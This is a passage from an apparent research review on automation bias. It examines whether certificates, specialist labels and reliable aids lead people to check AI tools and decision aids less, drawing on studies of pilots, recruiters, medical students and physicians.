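According to OwnYourAI, the certificate in the bacteria experiment also helped people to follow the system's advice when it was right, particularly if the system was unreliable overall. People who see a tool make mistakes may start to ignore its good advice too, and a certificate could counteract that. But an unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and this lowered their trust. Tausch and colleagues had predicted the same effect after a failed investment. They found a faint overall difference in how much trust the advisers lost, but no two advisers differed reliably.

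A certificate could also create a gap in checking by making people more careful with uncertified tools, rather than less careful with certified ones. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a certified system trusted an uncertified one less. If lawyers who hear about certified tools start checking ChatGPT more often but check the certified tool as often as before, they will check the certified tool less than ChatGPT, but will be no more likely to miss its errors than before. An experiment can distinguish this from complacency only if it includes a third group that has never heard of the certificate.

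Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label showing low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Higher ratings raised people's trust, their intention to use the product and the price they thought it was worth. Products without a label scored about the same as those with an intermediate rating, so people seem to assume an unknown AI product is moderately trustworthy. A low rating can therefore make them more cautious, which a seal that a product either has or lacks can't do as directly.

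### Tools described as specialists

The most direct test of a specialist label comes from health advice. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) randomly assigned 1,502 US adults to read advice from one of three sources. The sources were a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" described as a generative AI system custom-trained on medical data, and ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use. Each participant read three conversations in which a fictional patient asked about diet and cholesterol, chest discomfort, or freezing her eggs.

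The specialist label made no overall difference. The table shows averages for the first two conversations, except for competence, which participants rated after reading all three.

| Rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should take it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

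The AI nurse scored slightly below ChatGPT on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Judging by the published standard errors, any true credibility advantage for the AI nurse is unlikely to exceed about 0.06 points on the five-point scale. The researchers excluded anyone who could not say where the advice came from, so the result is not explained by people overlooking the label.

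Landrum and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each participant saw only one source, so had nothing to compare it with. ChatGPT is famous, while the AI nurse was unknown. People may also already regard general chatbots as competent in medicine, and the description of ChatGPT did not mention that it might make errors. Most of these reasons don't apply to a lawyer choosing between ChatGPT and a tool from a publisher she has used for years, because she knows both names, can compare the two, and may well have read the publisher's warnings about generic AI. The result is good evidence that the word "nurse" has little effect by itself, but weaker evidence about the effect of an established professional brand.

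The average may also hide differences between people. The more sceptical participants were of doctors, and the more confident that they understood their own health, the more competent they thought the AI nurse (a correlation of 0.18). Their ratings of ChatGPT's competence showed no such pattern. The correlation is weak and comes from an exploratory analysis. Landrum and colleagues cite earlier research that links this kind of scepticism to delaying or avoiding visits to the doctor. If the finding holds up, a specialist label appeals most to people who are less likely to ask a doctor whether the AI was right.

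The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as its source did. Half of the participants read advice that most people would expect, such as going straight to the emergency department with chest discomfort. The other half read advice that was correct but surprising, such as treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Surprising advice scored 3.12 for credibility, compared with 3.46 for expected advice. The difference was 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for diet, and it did not vary significantly with the source.

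This suggests that people decide what to doubt largely by whether it sounds right. That would help them catch an absurd error from any tool, labelled or not, but not a plausible one, such as a real court decision whose holding is slightly misstated. The experiment can't confirm this, because all the advice in these two conversations was accurate, so there were no errors to find. It also measured opinions about what a fictional patient should do, not whether participants would look anything up for themselves.

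### Clearance and stated accuracy

People say in surveys that approval and certification matter to them, but their answers may not predict their behaviour. In *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval*, 658 of 982 participants (67%) said it was fairly or very true that FDA approval of an AI tool was important. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey by Todd and Seay in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. Yet FinBot's certificate barely changed how much people invested.

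In a conjoint survey, people choose between imaginary products that differ in several ways at once, so they have to weigh safeguards against other things they want. For example, one medical AI tool might have FDA approval but perform only as well as an average doctor, while another lacks approval but outperforms specialists. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature counts. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* used this method with 3,000 people in the United States between December 2024 and January 2025. The AI's performance affected their choices far more than FDA approval did, although the FDA reviews performance data before it clears a device.

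Both surveys polled the public, who seldom check a medical AI system's output. Radiologists and other clinicians do that checking, and they may see clearance quite differently. The conjoint result does suggest that a claim about performance could be more persuasive than a seal. If so, a vendor's statement that its tool is 99% accurate may discourage checking more than a certificate would. Lijo's AI reviewer mostly stopped looking things up when he gave it a falsely low error rate, but a person might be more suspicious of the number.

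The confidence of a language model's wording also suggests how accurate it is. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Steyvers and colleagues that found a systematic gap between models' knowledge and users' estimates of it. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cabrera and colleagues helped people detect more errors by telling them which kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong.

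Both kinds of information help people decide which answers to check, whereas a single accuracy figure reassures them equally about every answer, including those on subjects where the tool is weak. A user who believes a tool is 99% accurate has no reason to check its answer on an obscure point of procedure more carefully than its answer on a famous case.

### The missing comparison

The review by Blanchard and colleagues covers AI advisers that an organisation offers in its own name, such as a hospital's medical assistant or an employer's research tool. The organisation's backing is itself a kind of label. They conclude that researchers do not yet have the evidence to show whether such advisers make people check less. Showing this would require comparing them with a baseline, such as conventional search, a source without AI, or whatever people would normally use.

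Most of the studies measure whether people rely on a tool, not whether they check its answers. If people accept more wrong answers from a certified tool, they may have checked less, or they may have found a contradiction and sided with the tool anyway. Researchers can't tell which from the number of accepted errors, and they can't rely on people's own accounts of how it went. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people shopping for cars with an AI search tool reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate.

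Researchers can already record whether people check an AI's answers. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that the review lists, people answering trivia questions could either use a language model's answer or look the answer up independently. Liu and colleagues logged how 77 people used a chatbot with planted misinformation to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. Those who relied on it too much tended to paste in whole paragraphs and not read the task properly at the start. These experiments varied the model's expressions of confidence and whether a search page was open. Varying whether the tool has a certificate in the same way would test premise 1 directly.

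The smaller the fall in checking that would matter, the more people such an experiment needs. In the earlier legal example, lawyers checked 80% of the general model's answers, and the tool with a 17% error rate lost its advantage only if checking fell to 32%. Detecting that fall would take about 20 people in each group, if each person made one decision and the researchers wanted the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect. The tool with a 33% error rate lost its advantage if checking fell to 71%. Detecting that smaller fall would take about 350 people in each group, which is fewer than the roughly 500 per group that Landrum and colleagues recruited.

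The difficult case is a specialised tool that is only slightly better than ChatGPT, where a fall from 80% to 78% could cancel its lead. Detecting that fall would take about 6,500 people in each group, or fewer if each person made many decisions. A vendor with thousands of customers could run this test more easily than a university, by showing a certificate to a random half of its users and recording how often each half opened the cited sources.

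## Cockpit and laboratory studies of people who stop checking

People can stop checking a machine just because it has been right so far, even if nobody has certified or recommended it. Psychologists have studied this for more than thirty years, first with pilots and then with students at simulated control panels. In the most useful experiments, they logged what people looked at before accepting the machine's advice, so they measured checking rather than trust.

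### Pilots in simulators

When an engine fails, an airline crew works through a checklist. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, used a simulated engine shutdown to compare a paper checklist with two electronic ones. The more automatic electronic checklist sensed the state of the aircraft. It indicated that the first engine was on fire and should be shut down, but the ordinary engine instruments showed that the first engine was recovering and the second was more badly damaged. With this checklist, 75% of crews shut down the first engine, compared with 25% of crews using paper. Crews with the more automatic checklist also discussed less information before they decided. Simulator studies with professional crews are usually small, so the size of the difference in shutdown rates is uncertain.

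In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave a false alert. One alert indicated an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although pilots said in the debriefing that such a message would not be enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Some also remembered seeing other signs of fire that were never there.

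Those false memories are a reason to doubt any study that asks people whether they checked. A pilot who falsely remembers a second sign of fire will honestly report that he cross-checked the alert. A lawyer could make the same mistake if she remembers reading a case but only saw its name in a summary.

Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable for how they flew, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check.

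Pilots can also follow an aid even when what they feel in the controls contradicts it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on in-flight icing. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail require different responses. One aid showed pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, and worse still if it had recommended a response.

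### When the aid misses something

Pilots without an aid make mistakes too, so an experiment needs an unaided group facing the same events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published one such experiment, with 80 students, in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight trials, 100 events called for a button press. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but the map and gauges were always right.

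The aid gave no prompt at six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave wrong instructions at another six events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. They did check too little for an aid that failed 12% of the time, in the sense that a glance at the gauges would have caught its errors. If people had kept using the aid in the same way, they would have started to do worse with it than without it once it failed at roughly 20% of events.

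The students underestimated the aid's reliability. At the end, they estimated on average that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. They thought it failed about three times as often as it did, yet they still missed events that it failed to announce. The economic models discussed earlier can't easily explain this, because in those models a user who thinks a tool is unreliable checks it more. Many of the students seem to have left the monitoring to the aid. Those who felt that it had taken on responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Telling people a tool's true error rate may therefore do less to restore checking than the models imply.

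Adding a second person didn't help much either. Skitka repeated the task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs who shared responsibility for monitoring. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. The co-pilots also had to do multiplication problems, which may have distracted them, but a parallel NASA study found that automation bias persisted in pairs of real pilots too.

People seem to check automation less when they are busy with other tasks. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others. Those with the constant system missed far more of its failures, even if its reliability was constantly low. But when monitoring the system was their only job, people detected its failures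 well. People seem to give up checking partly to free their attention for something else, and steady performance, good or bad, makes that easier.

### Recording what people look up

When an operator misses a failure, that alone doesn't show whether they checked for it. In 2008 a group in Berlin began measuring checking separately from missed failures, using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Valves leak or jam, sensors break, and an aid names the fault. The operator can accept the diagnosis and order a repair, or first test it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then stays visible for ten seconds. Because every fault has a known set of symptoms, the researchers could list the readings needed to test each diagnosis and count how many of them each person opened.

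In the first of these experiments, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. In another, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 75% did. According to Manzey and colleagues, most of these people had skipped readings they needed, and few people who opened all of them accepted the wrong diagnosis. Participants who had never seen the aid fail during training skipped more readings. These findings are direct evidence for the first two premises, although they concern experience with the aid rather than a label.

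People have to experience the same kind of failure they are meant to catch. In the experiment with the 75% error rate, from Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 people either trained with an aid that sometimes missed a fault or were only told that it might. Those who had experienced the misses watched more carefully for missed alarms afterwards, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully and accepted the wrong one just as readily. By analogy, a lawyer who has caught a research tool inventing a case may start looking up every case name but still not read the holdings.

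In a later experiment that complicates the earlier findings, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students for several hours and divided them into four groups of 14. One group had no aid, and the other three each had a different one. The first aid named the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out the actions itself once the operator agreed. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid was then right 18 times in a row and wrong the nineteenth time.

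During the 18 correct diagnoses, the students kept opening about 93.5% of the readings they needed and dropped ones that were useful but not essential. They checked somewhat less when the faults were harder. They opened 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and completed 91% of the steps for the most complex, which also required them to intervene in the system and see how it responded. The group with the most automated aid skipped more of these steps than the others.

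When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students using one accepted it. Only 1 of the 14 students without an aid got that fault wrong. Of the 18 who accepted the diagnosis, 7 had skipped information they needed, and the other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

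The checking rate was high and the catch rate was low. At most 24 people opened everything and caught the error, and 11 opened everything and missed it, so a complete check caught the error no more than 69% of the time. The unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly 93% of the time. Manzey and colleagues conclude from this and a second experiment that people follow wrong advice in three ways: they don't look, they look but decide to believe the aid anyway, or they look without taking in what they see.

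This means that click logs can miss careless checking. A measure like a record of which citations a lawyer opened would have counted those 11 students as careful. A label could also make people read each source less carefully without changing how many they open. If so, the experiment proposed at the end of the previous section would also need to record reading time and whether people catch planted errors.

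The aid was nonetheless well worth having. Over the three sessions in which the other students had an aid, the unaided group got about 9% of diagnoses wrong, or roughly 1.7 errors per person in 19 faults. The aided students got almost everything right except the last fault, on which they averaged 0.43 errors per person. If they had kept accepting wrong diagnoses at that rate, the aid would have had to be wrong about one time in five for them to do as badly as the unaided group. That is close to the figure for Skitka's students, though it's probably a coincidence. In both cases people would surely have become more suspicious before the aid got that bad. Manzey and colleagues found in their second experiment that a failure changes behaviour more strongly than a run of successes.

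### More automation, better routine and worse failures

The trade-off in these experiments appears to be general. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues pooled experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A higher degree means the machine does more of the work, for example by recommending an action as well as describing the problem. On average, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. This was most likely once the machine went from supplying information to choosing what to do.

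Individual experiments don't always follow the average. Among the Berlin students, 43% accepted the wrong diagnosis from the simplest aid, 50% from the middle one and 36% from the most automated, and those differences could easily be chance. When the researchers took all the aids away, students who had used the most automated aid, which carried out repairs for them, were slightly worse at controlling the system by hand than at the start, while the others had improved. Manzey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people with a more automated aid checked its diagnoses for longer. That aid gave them a fixed interval in which to veto its plan, so they may have had more time.

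The meta-analysis concerns how much of the job a machine does, not how accurate it is. A specialised legal tool that drafts a whole brief is more automated than a search engine, whether or not it is more reliable. When a lawyer moves from a general-purpose chatbot to such a tool, both automation and reliability may change, and either change could lead to more missed errors.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

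Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, directly tested whether a more accurate AI can lead people to worse decisions by making them try less hard. He starts from a model in which a recruiter can either go by the AI's signal about a candidate or put in the effort to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. She makes the effort only if the signal leaves enough doubt. She always investigates when the AI is useless, so she is always right, and she never needs to when it is perfect. In between, she sometimes accepts a signal that is strong but wrong, so her accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves.

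He hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software job and decided whether to interview each candidate, considering only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew which decisions were right. Recruiters judged the first 4 applications without AI and the next 8 with it, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

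He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, was right about 85% of the time, or always gave the true answer. They knew how accurate their AI was supposed to be. To measure effort, he recorded how long they spent on each application and how often they clicked to open parts of it. The table combines the average for recruiters without AI with his estimates of how far each AI changed it.

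| AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 | – |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74% |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 | 85% |

People with the better of the two imperfect AIs did no better than people with the worse one. It is less clear whether they did worse. They made about one percentage point fewer correct interview decisions, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence into a ten-point score. Recruiters with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher, which is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Judging by the published figures, the true effect of having the better AI could be anything from about four percentage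 points fewer correct decisions to two points more. Even a two-point gain would mean that most of the tool's ten-percentage-point improvement disappeared once people were using it.

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so the effort figures don't support the title's suggestion that the better AI made people doze off. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer than either group. A visibly flawed assistant seems to have made people work harder, perhaps because they had to weigh its recommendation as well as the application. Clicks did not differ significantly between any of the groups. As with the Berlin students, people opened about as much in each group but differed in how long they spent on it.

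Jason Collins raises a more basic objection in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). He points out that recruiters with the better AI, which was 85% accurate, would have been right 85% of the time if they had "fallen asleep" completely and followed every recommendation. They intervened and were right 74% of the time, so at least 10 of their 26 wrong decisions in every 100 came from overruling good advice. The residual error formula leaves this possibility out because it assumes that checking can only remove errors, not add them.

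This also exposes a weakness in the theory. Dell'Acqua assumes for simplicity that effort leads to the right answer, and says that the basic tension would remain without this assumption. But recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, less often than either AI. Extra effort has limited value when people judge worse than the tool they are checking. A lawyer can check a quotation much more reliably by opening the court decision and seeing whether it is there. The recruiters had no such source, only a short CV from which to guess a test score.

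Recruiters who described themselves as very experienced in hiring gained about 3 points from the 75% AI and 1 point from the 85% AI, while less experienced recruiters gained less than half a point from the 75% AI and 2.5 points from the 85% AI. This fits the idea that people who contribute the most themselves can lose the most by deferring to a tool. But the groups were small, and only one of the four gains was statistically distinguishable from zero.

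The experiment also described the two AIs differently. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had been performing "very well", that the company was "very pleased" with the results and that it had made "a few" mistakes. For the 75% AI, the text said "well", "pleased" and "some". Collins notes that nobody can tell whether the accuracy or the wording changed people's behaviour, and suspects that the accuracy figures had little effect. If he is right, a few words of praise from the supplier changed how long professionals spent on a decision, which would be more relevant to specialised tools than the result Dell'Acqua set out to find. Repeating the experiment with the descriptions swapped would show whether the wording was responsible.

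The study has been a working paper since 2022, and Collins noted in December 2024 that it was still unpublished. He expected the findings on time and effort to hold up better than those on accuracy. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, where Dell'Acqua works, has since presented it as foundational research. It also reached a wide audience through Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The claim about no AI is wrong, because recruiters with the 85% AI were right slightly more often than those without any, although that difference may also be chance.

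### Why airliners are a counterexample

The risk of dying on an airline flight has fallen to a small fraction of what it was in the 1960s, even as computers have taken over more of the flying. This suggests that better aids don't generally lead to worse results. Automation isn't the only reason for the fall, because engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and crew training improved over the same decades. But any harm from complacency about automation was too small to cancel those gains.

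One reason is that flight systems are extremely reliable. In the United States and Europe, manufacturers must show regulators that any failure likely to destroy an airliner is "extremely improbable", which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. If a crash costs $1 billion, an hour spent watching for such a failure would save $1 on average, even if the pilot were certain to catch it and prevent the crash. A pilot's hour costs far more than that and is better spent on something else.

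A certificate can justify less checking if it gives people accurate information about how often the system fails. It can replace a long record of carefully checked use, and it is available before the first flight. Without one, pilots would have to learn the failure rate from experience, and a lifetime of flying is too short to observe a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

But the once-in-a-billion-hours figure applies to the whole aircraft, including its backups, and the crew is one of them. A single speed sensor fails far more often than that. The aircraft survives such a failure because it has other sensors and because someone notices that they disagree. The certificate is therefore no reason for pilots to ignore their instruments, since it depends partly on pilots reading them and on rules that require pilots to compare one with another.

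Monitoring equipment gets harder as the equipment becomes more reliable. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) warned that cockpit computers had become so reliable that a pilot watching for deviations faced "a classic vigilance task", waiting for something that almost never happens. It linked people's limited ability to perform such tasks to accidents and near accidents, particularly when crews were tired.

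Certification can also rest on wrong assumptions about how people will respond. US regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX with a system that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it within seconds. In 2018 and 2019 two crews failed to regain control in time, and 346 people died. Regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft, and Boeing redesigned the system to compare two sensors. Few sellers of AI tools face an investigation like those that followed the crashes when a customer misses an error.

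### From instruments to written answers

The cockpit and laboratory studies show that people come to rely on an aid that usually works, even when researchers warn them about it. The numbers may not apply to a chatbot or a legal research tool, for several reasons.

People can check an instrument reading quickly. The Berlin students needed two to four readings for most faults, each one click away, and Skitka's students only had to glance at another part of the screen. A page of legal analysis may contain thirty claims, and checking one can require reading a long judgment. The earlier calculations about the effort of checking imply that people would check written answers less thoroughly than the students checked diagnoses. These experiments may therefore understate how much checking people skip when it takes an afternoon.

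Errors are also harder to spot in written answers than in sensor readings. A failed sensor often gives a reading that is absurd or contradicts the one next to it. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for a plan to treat a form of meningitis in patients with HIV. It produced an orderly plan that advised starting HIV drugs within two weeks, although a trial had shown that starting so early increases deaths. When they asked the newer GPT-4 to assess the plan, it rated it comprehensive and consistent with guidelines. As the researchers describe it, the dangerous sentence was as fluent and authoritative as the ones around it, so a non-specialist reader had no cue to question it. Current models are much better, but this difficulty has little to do with the model's age.

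Reliability also means something different for flight computers than for language tools. A flight computer does a fixed set of tasks under conditions that engineers can specify, so a failure rate per hour makes sense. A language tool's error rate depends on what the user asks.

Pilots and process operators usually find out about a failure soon, because the aircraft leaves its course or the oxygen level drops. That feedback made the participants in these experiments more careful, but lawyers rarely get it so quickly.

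Other differences make text easier to check. Most of these experiments gave people several tasks at once, and in the 1993 study people monitored well when that was their only task. A lawyer reviewing a memo can give it her full attention. She also has the whole memo in front of her and doesn't have to wait for a rare signal.

The finding most likely to apply to legal research is that 11 students opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. A lawyer who opens a cited case to confirm that it exists, but already believes the summary, is doing much the same thing. Experiments in which doctors prescribe drugs with the help of software that is sometimes wrong are closer to legal research than cockpit studies are.

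## Prescribing alerts and diagnostic advice

Hospital software often compares a doctor's prescription with the patient's conditions and other medicines, and shows an alert if the prescription conflicts with either. To check that an alert is correct, or that none was needed, the doctor has to read a drug reference.

### Right and wrong alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees. Each student used a simulated system to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient had a list of medicines to be prescribed, including one that was clearly dangerous for them. For three patients there were no alerts, and for another three the software correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one.

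The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check in the built-in drug reference. If an alert and the reference disagreed, the students were to trust the reference.

| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

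Correct alerts prevented most of the students' dangerous prescriptions. But when the software missed a danger, the students did much worse than they had without alerts. Nearly two thirds of false alerts led them to withhold a medicine the patient needed.

How often would the software have to be wrong for these effects to cancel out? If it is wrong for a share w of patients, students miss the dangerous medicine for 8.3 + 69.5w patients in 100, compared with 49.1 without alerts. The two are equal when:

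8.3 + 69.5w = 49.1, so w = 0.59

If withholding a safe medicine counts as much as prescribing a dangerous one, the totals are 56.5 errors per 100 patients without alerts, 13.6 with correct alerts and 142.1 with wrong ones. At these rates, the software no longer reduces errors overall when it is wrong for 33% of patients.

Both figures are well above the 20% or so at which the aids for Skitka's students and the Berlin engineering students would have stopped being useful. The medical students missed about half of the dangerous medicines when they worked alone, so they had less accuracy to lose when the software was wrong. If an experienced doctor missed 10% of dangerous medicines on her own, 2% with correct alerts and 40% with wrong ones (invented numbers), the software would stop helping her once it was wrong for 21% of patients.

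In real hospitals most prescriptions are safe, so false alerts matter more than they did in this experiment. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a study of MedAware, an AI system that monitors prescriptions, at two academic medical centres in Boston. In a random sample of its alerts, 79.7% were clinically valid. If doctors reacted to 100 such alerts as the students did, the 80 valid ones would prevent about 33 dangerous prescriptions and the other 20 would lead doctors to withhold about 11 needed medicines. That gain would disappear only if the system also missed more than 70 dangerous prescriptions for every 80 it flagged. These estimates are rough because doctors in practice override many alerts, which would shrink both effects.

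### What the students looked up

The prescribing system also logged which pages of the drug reference each student opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed these logs for six of the nine patients. They left out the other three because an interruption had disrupted the students' reading. The table shows how many students opened the page on the dangerous medicine, and how many missed the danger among those who opened it and those who didn't.

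| Alerts | Opened the page | Missed the danger after opening it | Missed the danger without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Correct | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Wrong | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

When the software had alerts but failed to flag the dangerous medicine, the share of students who looked it up fell by two thirds. Every student worked under all three conditions, and the researchers randomised which patient was paired with each condition, so the software almost certainly caused the fall. This is strong evidence that an aid can reduce checking even when its users have just heard that it makes mistakes.

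Less checking was correlated with more errors but may not have caused them, since careful students may both look up more and know more to begin with. Lyell and colleagues think skipping the reference page very likely did cause errors, which is plausible because the page contained the answer. When the alerts were correct, opening the page made almost no difference.

Students also seem to have relied less on what they already knew. Without alerts, 53 in 100 did not open the page, and about 22 of those 53 avoided the error anyway, presumably because they recognised the danger. When the software missed the danger, 85 in 100 did not open the page, and only about 15 of those 85 avoided the error. If the only change had been that fewer students opened the page, at least 22 should still have avoided it. A log of page views can't show this loss, because these students didn't open the page in either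 case.

Even when students opened the page after the software had missed the danger, almost half still prescribed the medicine, much like the engineering students who looked at every reading but accepted a wrong diagnosis. The figures for false alerts happen to be the same, with 45.9% of students who opened the relevant page withholding the safe medicine, compared with 82.8% of those who didn't.

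### Whether harder tasks made it worse

Some of the patients needed three medicines, while others needed eight and had more test results and symptoms to consider. Students were about as likely to open the relevant page in the longer cases as in the shorter ones. The 2017 analysis also found no significant difference in how often wrong alerts misled them, though Lyell and colleagues had expected students to rely more on the software in the longer cases. Interruptions made no significant difference either.

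Among students who opened at least one page, reading took up a smaller share of the time on long cases than on short ones (an estimated 19.5% versus 33.6%). The median times were 5 minutes 25 seconds for a long case and 2 minutes 45 seconds for a short one, so students read for roughly a minute in both, even though a long case had eight medicines and a short one had three. Lawyers might similarly spend a fixed amount of time checking a memo, however many citations it contains.

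Surprisingly, this less thorough reading didn't lead to more errors. One explanation is that even the short cases were hard for students. Without alerts, they missed the danger in 46% of the short cases and 48% of the long ones. Overload doesn't seem to be the main cause of the errors. In another analysis of the same experiment, which Lyell and colleagues cite, students who missed the danger reported a lower mental load than those who caught it, so they seem to have been trying less hard.

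### Reading silence as approval

People can easily mistake a missing alert for a recommendation. In *When Silence Signals Safety*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón (2026) argue that AI makes this more likely. Some hospitals now use AI to screen prescriptions, choose which ones a pharmacist should review and suppress alerts that it classes as low-risk. Most prescriptions then go through without comment. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue that, over time, staff come to treat the lack of an alert as confirmation that a prescription is safe, and stop making that judgement themselves. Their editorial presents no new data, as they acknowledge.

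The students' behaviour supports the argument, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of a missing alert. Whenever the software missed the dangerous medicine, it also gave a false alert about another one. Some students may have concluded that they had found the patient's problem and stopped looking. Testing the effect of a missing alert alone would require cases in which the software misses the danger and gives no alert at all.

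It is reasonable, up to a point, to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a prescription is safe. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous and the software flags 40 of them, with no false alerts. The 960 that it doesn't flag include 10 dangerous ones, so a prescription without an alert has about a 1% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% for all prescriptions. A pharmacist who checks the unflagged prescriptions less carefully may be making good use of her time.

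But the lack of an alert is evidence only about the errors that the software looks for. If it checks for interactions between medicines but ignores doses, the lack of an alert is no evidence that the dose is right. Users who don't know what the software covers can't tell what they still need to check themselves. The students were in this position, because the researchers didn't tell them what kinds of error would trigger an alert.

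Prescribing software that gives fewer, more relevant alerts should help doctors take them seriously, but doctors may also read more into the absence of an alert. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety*, Sheba Medical Center in Israel found that MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old rule-based system, and that they were five times as clinically relevant. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues add that an AI system can get worse without anyone noticing, as hospitals change which drugs they use and which patients they treat. If it starts to miss more errors, it will produce fewer alerts, and a manager could mistake that for better prescribing.

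*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a review which found that electronic prescribing with decision support reduced prescribing errors in hospitals, so the findings above don't mean that hospitals should switch their alerts off. The evidence that patients come to less harm is weaker. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues cite another review in which better alert statistics were often not accompanied by reliable reductions in harm.

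### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

Alerts are short and concern one medicine at a time, whereas a language model can offer a whole diagnosis with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model, as well as their usual references. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

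Blinded assessors scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians also chose the right diagnosis less often with the planted errors, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

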